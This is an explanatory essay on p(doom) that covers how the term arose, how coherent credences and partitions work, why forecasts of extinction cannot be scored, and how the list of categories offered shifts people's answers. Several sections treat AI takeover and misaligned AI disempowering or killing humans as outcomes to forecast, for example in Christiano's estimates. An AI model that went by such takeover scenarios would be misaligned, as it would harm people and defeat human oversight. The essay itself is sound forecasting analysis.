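# Does a single probability for AI outcomes mean anything, or does it hide a division into scenarios?

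## What does one probability for the outcome of AI say?

P(doom) is the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) leads to a catastrophe for humanity. Researchers, company heads and journalists use it to sum up a person's view of the technology's future in one percentage. Two people who both answer "10%" may still disagree widely. One may be giving the probability that AI kills every human by 2036, and the other the probability that people lose control of their own affairs this century. One may assign most of the remaining 90% to prosperity, and the other to AI research stalling. They may also have answered different questions. An interviewer may have asked one of them for a probability of doom, and asked the other to divide 100 points among six possible futures.

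### Origin and spread

The earliest known use of the term p(doom) is in a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. Tyler wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that scaring people might be good marketing. The term remained insiders' shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public about AI. In *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area that year where the icebreaker was to give your name and your p(doom).

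Newspapers were writing about the term P(doom) before the end of 2023. It returned to the news in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, putting the chance at ">10% within the next decade". By October, the economist Harford (2026) was calling the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*.

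Published estimates of the probability of AI doom cover almost the whole scale. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 10–20% from Hinton. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust; Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, puts his estimate at effectively zero. Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. Their views fell into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Only about a tenth of those he contacted replied, so the clusters may not hold for AI experts in general.

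Some people who give these probabilities have little confidence in them. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The AI researcher Katja Grace, after a long calculation that came out at 19%, advised her audience not to rely on the figure much because she might change it the next day.

*Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay against p(doom), compares the spread of estimates to cardiologists looking at the same scans and putting the risk of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the cardiologists would all be estimating the same event and people who state a p(doom) often are not. But different definitions can hardly explain the whole gap between nearly zero and 99.99%.

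### Credence, event and partition

A p(doom) is a credence, a probability that expresses one person's degree of belief. Someone who is 80% confident that something will happen has a credence of 0.8 in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* builds this idea from a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. For AI, each possibility is one complete way the future could go. An event is a set of these possibilities, so "AI causes human extinction by 2100" is the set of all futures in which that happens.

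A partition divides all the possible futures into categories that do not overlap and leave nothing out. The simplest one has two categories, doom and no doom. "No doom" is a residual category, because it holds everything that the question did not name, from a golden age to a world in which AI turned out to be a modest convenience. A slightly finer partition, useful as an illustration, has three categories:

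- doom, in which AI causes catastrophe;
- bloom, in which AI makes life much better;
- stagnation, in which AI progress stalls, or people halt it, before it transforms society.

These three categories don't cover a future in which AI transforms society and leaves people about as well off as before, so a strict division would add a fourth category, "other".

Credences over a partition should obey a few rules. None may be negative, and together they must sum to 1. The credence in an event must also equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it up. That last rule is additivity, and for doom it gives

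P(doom) = P(d₁) + P(d₂) + … + P(dₙ)

where d₁ to dₙ are the separate ways in which doom can come about. Scribner reports that experts generally worry about two broad paths, people turning powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it. Suppose someone gives the weapon path 4% and the loss-of-control path 6%. Her p(doom) is 10%. If she now splits loss of control into a sudden version at 2% and a gradual one at 4%, the total is still 10%. The paths must not overlap, however. If a government arms an AI system and then loses control of it, that future belongs on one path or the other, since counting it on both would inflate the sum.

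Philosophers often defend these rules with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person would accept one at a time and that together guarantee a loss. The argument assumes that someone with a credence of, say, 0.07 in an event should be willing to pay $7 for a ticket that wins $100 if the event occurs. Take a person who puts doom as a whole at 10%, and so no doom at 90%, but who answers 7% and 8% when someone asks about the two paths separately. He would pay $7 for a ticket on the weapon path, $8 for one on loss of control and $90 for one on no doom. He has spent $105. Exactly one ticket will win, so he gets back $100 and loses $5 whatever happens. (Nobody could collect on extinction, of course. The bets serve only to expose the inconsistency.)

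So a person with coherent credences keeps the same probability of doom when someone divides doom, or the remaining outcomes, into more scenarios. But coherence does not determine what that probability should be. As the Cosmos Institute points out, a p(doom) of 95% and one of 50% can both be coherent.

### Checking a forecast

Most forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, and one standard for judging them is calibration. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) defines a forecaster as well calibrated if, among all the questions to which she gave a probability close to p, the share that came out "yes" is also close to p. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a ceasefire a 17% chance, the number deserves some trust because she has given many other events the same chance and roughly 17% of them happened. Calibration describes her record over many questions,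 so it cannot show that any one of her forecasts was right.

The other standard is a scoring rule, a formula that grades probabilities against outcomes. The Brier score takes the forecast, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the difference. Lower is better. Suppose three forecasters each answer ten questions, and one of the ten events occurs:

| Forecast on every question | Score for each non-event | Score for the event | Average |
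|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster whose 10% matched the actual frequency gets the best Brier score. Researchers like this scoring rule because a forecaster can expect her best score by reporting what she really believes.

However, it gives little credit for skill with rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example of 100 questions, half about coin tosses and half about events that occur 5% of the time. A forecaster who knows only those frequencies averages about 0.149. One who predicts every rare event perfectly but still guesses at the coin tosses improves only to 0.125. Someone with no insight into rare events could reach the same score by separating the 50-50 questions into those with a 72% chance and those with a 28% chance, and being right about those chances. A good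 overall score may therefore be weak evidence of how well a forecaster predicts unlikely and terrible events.

Extinction raises a worse difficulty. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent decades measuring the accuracy of expert predictions, had a remedy for vague forecasts, which Harford summarises as pinning the forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Waiting doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. The lower forecast gets the better score in every case where someone is alive to score it. A forecaster who cares about her record should therefore say 0%, whatever she believes, so the scoring rule no longer rewards honesty.

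The Cosmos Institute asks what outcome could show that a p(doom) of 30% was wrong. No single outcome could, but the same is true of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. We can judge a weather forecaster by thousands of other days' forecasts, but we have no comparable set of extinctions for judging a p(doom).

Researchers have tried indirect ways to judge forecasters. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-run questions) also had to predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the risk of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the people who best understood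 their opponents' arguments saw less danger. That is plausible, but the pattern could also arise because people often assume that others think as they do. Anyone who holds the majority view would then find the group easy to predict, so people with low estimates would seem perceptive wherever such estimates are common. In either case, the exercise tests how well participants know other people's opinions, rather than how well they predict the future.

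Another approach is to forecast disasters small enough to observe. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which automated forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The estimates for smaller losses can be checked over time, and Harford thinks we might well learn something about the larger risks from them. How much we learn depends on whether small and large disasters have the same causes. A deadly attack planned with a chatbot would be much stronger evidence about misuse than about whether people can keep control of systems more capable than themselves.

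### Three different complaints

Whether an untestable probability can mean anything is a separate dispute. The more ordinary objections to p(doom) are that the event is vague, that the number leaves out how the rest of the probability is distributed, and that the number depends on the categories offered. People tend to conflate these three objections.

The most familiar problem is that the outcome is vague. Scribner notes that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, takes the phrase in his title from the AI researcher Samuel Marks and asks what outcomes could be *similarly* bad. Deadlines also get lost. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade"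 correctly, but a few lines later gives Hubinger's forecast as destruction by 2030, about six years earlier.

An unstated condition can do as much damage. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, observes that some people mean the chance of dying from AI within a certain number of years, while others mean the chance of dying *if* someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities. The two are linked by a formula that follows from additivity:

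P(doom) = P(doom | AGI) × P(AGI) + P(doom | no AGI) × P(no AGI)

In P(doom | AGI), the upright bar means "given". Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century and a 20% chance of bringing doom if it does, and that AI is harmless otherwise, can truthfully answer 20% if they assume AGI arrives or 10% if they don't. Stating the event, the deadline and any condition removes the ambiguity, and King recommends doing so with anyone who understands probability.

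Even a probability for a precisely defined event leaves most of the future undescribed. Someone who expects doom with 10% probability, bloom with 80% and stagnation with 10% has the same p(doom) as someone who gives doom 10%, bloom 10% and stagnation 80%. Harford retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a maker of mainframe computers. Its planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but had given little thought to what kind of machine would supply it. Their total might have been exactly right, but they could not have predicted laptops and game consoles from it, however precisely they defined "computing power". They needed a forecast for each kind of machine, just as a forecast about AI needs a probability for each category of the partition.

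The dependence on categories is harder to fix. By additivity, the list of alternatives should not affect a person's probability of doom, but psychologists have found that people's judgments shift with the list, an effect called partition dependence. Defining doom exactly does not prevent this, because the other options can still change. Asking for the full breakdown does not prevent it either, and may spread the problem, because people then give every figure in response to that particular list. To measure how much the list affects the answers, a researcher has to ask comparable groups about the same event, give each group a different set of categories, and compare the answers.

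## Which futures count as doom, and what is left over?

Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a collection of AI scenarios and published estimates, separates four questions that people may be answering when they give a p(doom): whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will simply go very badly. Someone can sensibly give a different probability for each, and which futures count as "no doom" also depends on the question.

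### Definitions in use

The narrowest and clearest definition of doom is human extinction, but it can give odd results. One LessWrong writer reports meeting people who put their p(doom) at about 0% even though they expect AI to kill almost everybody and keep only some thousands alive for science or for trade with aliens.

A wider definition adds permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never regain control of their future. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class this as an existential risk, along with extinction and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. (The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting studies on AI, counts extinction and unrecoverable collapse.) Grey and Segerie class catastrophic risks separately. These affect around a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. An engineered pandemic that killed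 800 million people would therefore not count as an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered, though many people would call it doom.

Other people use "doom" to mean an AI takeover, whether or not humans survive it. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, describes this as a world governed by AI systems that don't share our values and don't care a lot about helping us. He says such a world may not be terrible, although he expects it to be pretty bad. Takeover overlaps with disempowerment, but they aren't the same. A dictator with an obedient army of machines could permanently disempower everyone else without any AI taking over.

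Globaia maps its scenarios by how much control humans keep and how well they fare. The map makes it easier to see why a future can count as doom under one definition but not another. Extinction is at the bottom of both scales. A comfortable life under AI rule is low on control and fairly high on wellbeing, so it counts as doom for someone who cares most about self-government but may not for someone who cares most about wellbeing.

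Some definitions of doom restrict the cause as well as the outcome. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a p(doom) of 2.6%, which is the chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, kills or disempowers everyone. The same writer sees about an 8% chance that AI is used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, so the 2.6% covers only about a quarter of the combined risk.

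In a comment under *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Vladimir Nesov imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who both think that humans will very probably lose power to AI. Alice counts that as doom and gives a p(doom) of 90%. Bob uses "doom" to mean that everyone dies, so he answers 5% and says that building AI is worth the risk. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge, and they never discuss their real disagreement, which is whether building AI is worth losing power.

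### Bostrom's four classes

The widest definition in common use comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to drastically and permanently reduce its potential. In a 2013 paper, he sorted existential catastrophes into four classes. They all refer to technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has nearly as much productivity and control over nature as it could ever achieve.

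- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation might collapse and fail to recover, level off, or go through an endless cycle of collapse and recovery.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. Machines might replace people, for instance, and turn out not to be conscious.
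- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

Permanent stagnation counts as doom in this scheme, but a stall in AI progress normally does not. If AI research stalls in 2030, people can still cure diseases, grow richer and resume progress in 2130. The stall would become permanent stagnation only if it never ended and kept humanity below technological maturity. A worldwide ban on advanced AI could do this if it lasted forever and humanity could not reach maturity without such AI. People who support a permanent ban to prevent extinction might then be supporting another kind of existential catastrophe, as Bostrom defines the term.

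The words "drastically" and "potential" in Bostrom's definition are also hard to interpret. Writers on LessWrong have argued about a future in which AI systems take the 4 billion or so galaxies within reach and leave humanity only the Solar System. This seems to fit the definition, because humanity would lose nearly everything it could have had. Yet everyone alive might be better off than today, and one commenter called it a good outcome. The writer who raised the case concluded that a p(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe.

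That conclusion depends on debatable readings. Another commenter pointed out that Bostrom wrote of *Earth-originating* intelligent life, which includes AI systems built by people. On that reading, the loss of the galaxies is a catastrophe only if the AI systems do nothing worthwhile with them. A third commenter would count a loss as drastic only above roughly 99.999% of humanity's potential. Bostrom's definition gives no threshold, and whether a loss is permanent may not be computable. In another comment under *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Christiano advises people to talk directly about extinction, takeover or whichever concrete outcome they mean.

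### Christiano's separate estimates

Christiano had followed that advice himself. After seeing people misinterpret figures he had given on a podcast, he published a set of separate estimates in 2023:

| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build; 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through takeover; 9% through other causes, such as a more destructive war |
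| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without takeover; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

"Powerful AI" here means AI that makes human labour obsolete. The 11% in the second row is already part of the 22% in the first, so the two rows can't be added. Christiano therefore expects most humans to survive in half of all takeovers. The last row counts each outcome only once (22 + 9 + 15 = 46).

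Any of the three totals could be reported as his p(doom). Grey and Segerie list him at 46%, which makes him look much more worried than Hinton or Amodei. If they had chosen his takeover figure of 22%, he would have looked about as worried as Amodei, whose range is 10–25%. Grey and Segerie warn that definitions and timeframes vary, but a reader can't correct for that without knowing which question each person answered.

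Christiano asked readers to treat the figures as having half a significant digit. He said that he might answer 50% one day and 66% or 33% on another, and that only the 15% had much to do with his job. One reader replied with his own breakdown, which gave 31% to doom, 36% to a fine outcome, and the remaining 33% to futures that fit none of his categories. Most people who quote a p(doom) have no category for such futures, so they end up counting their doubts about the whole scheme as either "doom" or "no doom".

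### Five worlds

Christiano divides the bad outcomes finely but leaves the other 54% undivided. The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak divided the whole range of outcomes in *Five Worlds of AI* (April 2023). They first ask whether AI fizzles out. If it doesn't, they ask whether civilisation continues in a recognisable form, and then whether the result is good or bad.

- **AI-Fizzle:** AI runs out of steam fairly soon. It still replaces some jobs and raises productivity, but like nuclear power it disappoints early hopes.
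- **Futurama:** AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one and remains a tool. It does harm at times, mostly through human negligence or malice, and a lot more good.
- **AI-Dystopia:** the technology is much the same as in Futurama, but it serves surveillance, enriches a tiny elite and removes people's power to resist by refusing orders.
- **Singularia:** AI improves itself without human help and treats people as a benevolent god might.
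- **Paperclipalypse:** AI improves itself in the same way and wipes people out, because it is hostile or merely indifferent to them.

Someone who counts only Paperclipalypse as doom and someone who also counts AI-Dystopia will both say they are estimating doom, but their estimates can differ widely. In Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), a running forecast with 245 participants, the crowd in late 2025 gave Futurama 30.6%, AI-Dystopia 24.4% and Singularia 19%, which leaves 26% for the other two worlds. Counting AI-Dystopia as doom would raise the crowd's p(doom) by 24 percentage points.

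The five worlds are not a strict partition, as Aaronson and Barak acknowledge. They concentrated on extreme cases, and they allow for mixtures, shifts from one world to another, and futures that none of the five describes. They also accept that one person's Futurama may be another's AI-Dystopia, just as people today disagree about whether modern technology has mainly lifted billions out of poverty or made a few people rich. The physicist John Preskill asked which world includes a future in which we all become cyborgs. Aaronson replied that it was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one sees life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither. The Metaculus question closes at the end of 2049, when someone will have to decide how to classify such cases.

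AI-Fizzle is also ambiguous, because its meaning depends on when progress stalls. AI in 2026 is far more capable than it was in April 2023, so a stall now would leave the world much more changed than a stall then would have. A forecaster who gives "AI progress stalls" a 25% probability should also say at what level of capability she expects the stall.

### The futures that two-sided debate leaves out

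A reader commented under the five-worlds post that one camp in AI safety seemed to be arguing over whether AI would lead to Futurama or AI-Dystopia, and the other over whether it would lead to Singularia or Paperclipalypse. Neither camp expected AI to fizzle, and the reader thought they could not agree because each took its own pair of outcomes for granted.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) makes a related complaint with a chart of four squares. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take bottlenecks such as regulation and the slow pace at which organisations change. Many heads of AI companies and, surprisingly, some of the industry's strongest critics belong at the top left, because they expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. The critics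 want to slow the technology down for that reason. People who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them belong at the bottom right.

Kapoor and his co-authors place themselves at the top right, where they find few others. They consider AI transformative and expect its effects to arrive at the pace of human and organisational change. In their medical example, people at the top left predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and people at the bottom right answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and his co-authors agree about the trials but ask whether society could make drug testing faster.

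Their chart sorts attitudes to AI rather than outcomes, but the neglected attitude goes with a neglected kind of future, in which AI changes a great deal over several decades while institutions adapt well in some places and badly in others. Narayanan and Kapoor had described something close to this future in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and contrasted this with utopias and dystopias that both treat AI as something like a separate species. Morris (2026), in *VET*, also treats this view as a separate category, sorting public talk about AI into Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy.

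A p(doom) can still be correct, because "no doom" includes the normal-technology future, along with every kind of bloom and stagnation. But a listener who has heard only from enthusiasts and doomsayers may take a 10% chance of doom to mean a 90% chance of utopia.

### One person, six outcomes

Suppose a woman has thought about what AI will do by 2100 and holds these credences:

| Outcome | Credence |
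|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 4% |
| AI takes over and humans survive | 6% |
| Permanent stagnation, for example under a regime that uses AI to freeze society for good | 5% |
| AI progress stalls | 25% |
| Ordinary transformation, with gains and losses | 40% |
| Bloom | 20% |

Her credences sum to 100%. The same credences give a p(doom) of 4% if doom means extinction, 10% if it includes takeover with survivors and 15% if it also includes permanent stagnation.

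Now suppose that someone asks her to assume that AI does not stall. She removes the 25% and divides what remains by 0.75, so that it sums to 100% again. The 10% becomes 10 ÷ 0.75, or about 13%. Her other two answers rise in the same proportion:

| Definition of doom | All futures | Assuming AI does not stall |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 4% | 5% |
| Extinction or takeover | 10% | 13% |
| Extinction, takeover or permanent stagnation | 15% | 20% |

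She can therefore give any of six answers between 4% and 20%, all of them honest.

A change of deadline moves the number again, and by an amount that the number itself doesn't reveal. Globaia converts forecasts for 2100 into yearly risks with the formula

1 − P = (1 − p)⁷⁵

where P is the probability of disaster by 2100 and p is the risk in each of 75 years. The left side is the chance of getting through the whole period. The right side is the chance of getting through each year in turn, assuming that the risk is always the same. For a P of 10%, p comes to about 0.14% a year, which makes only 1.4% over the first ten years. If the woman thinks instead that half of the danger falls in the first decade, her ten-year figure is 5%. A constant risk is a reasonable assumption for a dam, which is what Globaia compares these forecasts with. It suits AI less well, because many people expect the danger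 to peak around the arrival of some particular system.

Some estimates can't be converted into a yearly risk. AI experts in a forecasting tournament estimated a 3% chance of AI causing extinction by 2100, which Globaia converts to about 1 in 2,500 a year. It can't convert the 10% from a well-known survey of AI researchers, because the survey set no date.

Removing the deadline altogether can raise her probability of extinction or takeover, because a stall that lasts until 2100 may end in 2120. Suppose that every stall eventually ends, that the futures which follow divide in the same proportions as her other five outcomes, and that those outcomes are final. Her 25% for a stall is then divided among those five outcomes, and that probability rises from 10% to 13%, the figure she gave for the case where AI does not stall. For someone who thinks stalls are temporary, the probability that extinction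 or takeover ever happens is the same as the probability that it happens if AI doesn't stall.

### Should people drop the term?

Isaac King thinks this kind of ambiguity is a reason to stop using p(doom). Part of his argument in *Stop talking about p(doom)* is that each meaning of the term brings its own dispute. Depending on the meaning, people may disagree about whether language models can lead to AGI at all, whether AGI would quickly become superintelligent, or whether superintelligence would be hard to align. Two people who haven't agreed on a meaning can end up arguing about different questions. King notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI *ever* kills us, and that some people include nuclear war and climate change.

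A commenter under King's post showed that even the link to AI is hard to define. She made up a model in which AI causes a doom that people could otherwise have avoided (5%), AI prevents a doom that would otherwise have happened (15%), and humans cause doom with or without AI (50%). She then asked what single number this amounted to. The answer could be the total probability of doom, the part that AI causes, or the net change that AI makes to the total, which in her model is a reduction.

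King also argues that explicit probabilities make warnings about AI less persuasive. Most people find such numbers weird, he writes, and attaching them to a claim that already sounds weird makes both easier to reject. He says campaigners against climate change and nuclear war convinced the public without relying mainly on such numbers. He also thinks p(doom) has become a way for people worried about AI to show they belong to the group. He calls all this speculation, and the first commenter to reply disagrees. When people say only that AI is "risky", the commenter argues, others can answer that every technology is risky and we are still here. The commenter sees no way to counter that answer without probabilities.

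The ambiguity argument is the better of the two, but it only gives people a reason to define doom whenever they use the word, which is a weaker conclusion than King's. In 2026 a LessWrong writer who called p(doom) a "dumb meme" argued that in practice people don't define it. In his view, if someone says she is worried about AI, people notice that the statement is vague and ask what she means, but they don't ask about "P(doom) = 40%" because it sounds exact.

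Some people who replied defended the number as a rough measure. Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview show *Doom Debates*, conceded that arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests don't accept even a range of 10–90%, and he finds that their views on policy often follow from this. He recalled that a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball became much clearer once Tegmark had put his figure above 90% and Ball had put his below 0.1%. He estimates that asking for the number yields about one bit of information, as much as the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

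That seems right for gaps this large. The woman with six outcomes could make her answer five times larger by choosing a different definition and condition, but Tegmark's figure is at least 900 times Ball's. A difference between 10% and 20%, however, may not reflect any disagreement.

The writer's other main complaint is that p(doom) is fatalistic. He has met people whose p(doom) is low because they expect humanity to see the danger and slow down, but listeners take the low number to mean that there is no need to slow down. One commenter replied that his own best and worst choices would change the probability by less than 0.01 percentage points, so he could forecast doom much as he would the weather. That is a fair answer for most individuals, but it works less well for the head of an AI company or a government, because a leader who predicts that rivals will never slow down gives those rivals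 a reason not to.

A contributor to another LessWrong discussion, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, suggests separating two probabilities: doom if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques, and doom all things considered. The first depends mostly on how hard the problem is, and the second also depends on how competently humanity deals with it. Such figures can differ widely. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover by AI that humans build at 15%, allowing for the efforts he expects people to make. When a reader asked about a world that made no effort to avoid takeover, he said about 50%, and added that it was not entirely clear what "no effort" would mean.

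## How do the categories on offer change the probability people give?

People give different probabilities when only the list of options changes, an effect called partition dependence. One of its best-known demonstrations uses a car that will not start.

### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to divide a failure into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein drew one for a car that fails to start, with seven branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine trouble, vandalism, and "all other problems". They asked people to estimate how many of 100 such failures belonged to each branch. Other people got a tree without three of the branches, including ignition, but they could still count ignition faults under "all other problems".

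University students who saw the full tree assigned about 20 cases to the starting system, 14 to the ignition, 5 to vandalism and 8 to all other problems. The pruned tree left out the first three branches, so students who saw it should have assigned about 47 cases to "all other problems". They assigned 14. They moved most of the rest to the branches they could see, and the battery's share rose from 26 cases to 43. Experienced garage mechanics did somewhat better. Based on the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree, those who saw the pruned tree should have assigned 44 cases to "all other problems", but they assigned about 22.

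A question about AI that offers only extinction, prosperity and "other" is a pruned tree, because it puts outcomes such as stagnation and a comfortable life under AI rule under "other". If people answer as the students did, they will give "other" too low a probability and overestimate extinction and prosperity.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a branch in two made it seem more important, whereas adding detail to the tree made little difference. By analogy, describing extinction at length within one option might hardly change its probability, but adding a second option labelled "gradual loss of control" could raise the total probability of doom.

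### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The probability that A is true rather than B is A's share of the total support:

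P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Tversky and Koehler then assumed that unpacking an event, which means replacing it with a list of the ways it could happen, never reduces its support and usually adds to it. If A₁ and A₂ are the two ways in which A can happen, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In one study, students judged the probability that a death in the United States had a particular cause. On average they gave "natural causes" 58%. The separate averages for heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. The increase was larger for unnatural causes, from 32% as a single category to 53% when the estimates for separate causes were added up.

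For p(doom), suppose doom has a support of 1 and "no doom" has a support of 9, in arbitrary units because only the shares matter. The judged probability of doom is then 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. Unpacking doom into a weapon path with a support of 0.8 and a loss-of-control path with 0.7 raises its probability to 1.5 ÷ 10.5, or 14%. If doom instead stays whole and "no doom" is unpacked into bloom, stagnation and ordinary transformation, with a combined support of 12, the probability of doom falls to 1 ÷ 13, or 8%. A campaigner or an enthusiast can therefore change the answer by naming more ways to die or to flourish, without offering any new evidence.

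The formula also makes the probabilities of A and "not A" sum to 100%, however each is described. So even if a person's probabilities for doom and no doom sum to 100%, they may still depend heavily on how the two outcomes were described.

Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking has less effect when people judge frequencies, such as how many deaths out of 100, than when they judge the probability of a single case. This finding is little help with AI, because there is only one future to judge.

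### Is Sunday one of two possibilities or one of seven?

Unpacking a category may remind people of causes they had forgotten. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), by the psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, describes a question where there was nothing to forget. Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the following week would be Sunday. These are the same event, apart from ties.

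The first wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday is hotter or that it isn't. Someone who knew nothing else would give each a probability of 1/2, which is called the ignorance prior. The second wording suggests a list of seven days, so its ignorance prior is 1/7. Fox and Rottenstreich found that people's answers leaned towards the ignorance prior for the wording they saw. Across three questions of this type, 49% of the people who got the list wording answered with the list's ignorance prior, compared with 19% of those who got the yes-or-no wording.

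To test whether the list wording makes any event sound less likely, they asked whether the week's warmest day would fall on a weekday. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so the list suggests 71%, while a yes-or-no question suggests 50%. The list wording produced higher answers, averaging 72% against 61% for the yes-or-no wording.

The effect persisted when people had some relevant information. Participants read part of a reference letter for a job applicant and estimated her chance of an offer. The median answer was 40% when the wording suggested a one-in-two chance and 23% when it suggested one in ten.

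In *Partition-Edit-Count* (2004), Fox and Jonathan Levav found that people typically reach such answers by dividing the possibilities into cases they treat as interchangeable, ruling out those they can, and counting the rest. This works well for dice, but for AI the interchangeable cases are likely to be whatever options the questionnaire lists.

### A simple anchoring model

When people have some knowledge, counting is only the start. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that a typical person begins with equal probabilities for all the listed categories and then adjusts them, but not far enough. The simplest way to write this is as a weighted average:

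judged probability = w × b + (1 − w) × k/n

Here b is the probability that the person's evidence supports, n is the number of categories on the list, and k is the number of those that belong to the event. The weight w runs from 0, for someone who only counts categories, to 1, for someone who ignores the list.

Suppose a man's evidence supports a 10% chance of doom and his w is 0.6. Both inputs are illustrative.

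| Categories offered | k/n | Calculation | Judged p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, no doom | 1/2 | 6% + 20% | 26% |
| Doom, bloom, stagnation | 1/3 | 6% + 13% | 19% |
| Five categories, one of them doom | 1/5 | 6% + 8% | 14% |
| Five categories, three of them doom | 3/5 | 6% + 24% | 30% |

His evidence never changes, but his answer more than doubles between the third row and the fourth. Both of those lists have five categories, so p(doom) depends on the share of categories that count as doom, not on the length of the list.

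If someone gives a probability for every category on a list, then under the model their answers sum to 100% whichever list they see. A researcher who sees only one list therefore can't tell from the total that the choice of categories affected the answers.

In the model, people's answers also differ less than their evidence does. Suppose a second person has the same w but evidence that supports 90%. On any of these lists, the two people's answers will be 48 percentage points apart, although their evidence supports probabilities 80 points apart. A survey may therefore make experts seem closer together than they are, because they all started from the same list.

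The linear form breaks down for very small probabilities. With two categories and a w of 0.6, nobody can answer below 20%, yet some groups of superforecasters have put human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%. To answer that low, a forecaster would need a w of at least 0.992. Perhaps such forecasters hardly anchor at all. Another version of the model applies the same weights to the logarithm of the odds, which allows much smaller answers. Someone with a w of 0.6 whose evidence supports 0.1% would then answer about 1.6% with two categories and 0.9% with five, one of which is doom. These answers are more believable, but going from two categories to five still lowers the answer by nearly half.

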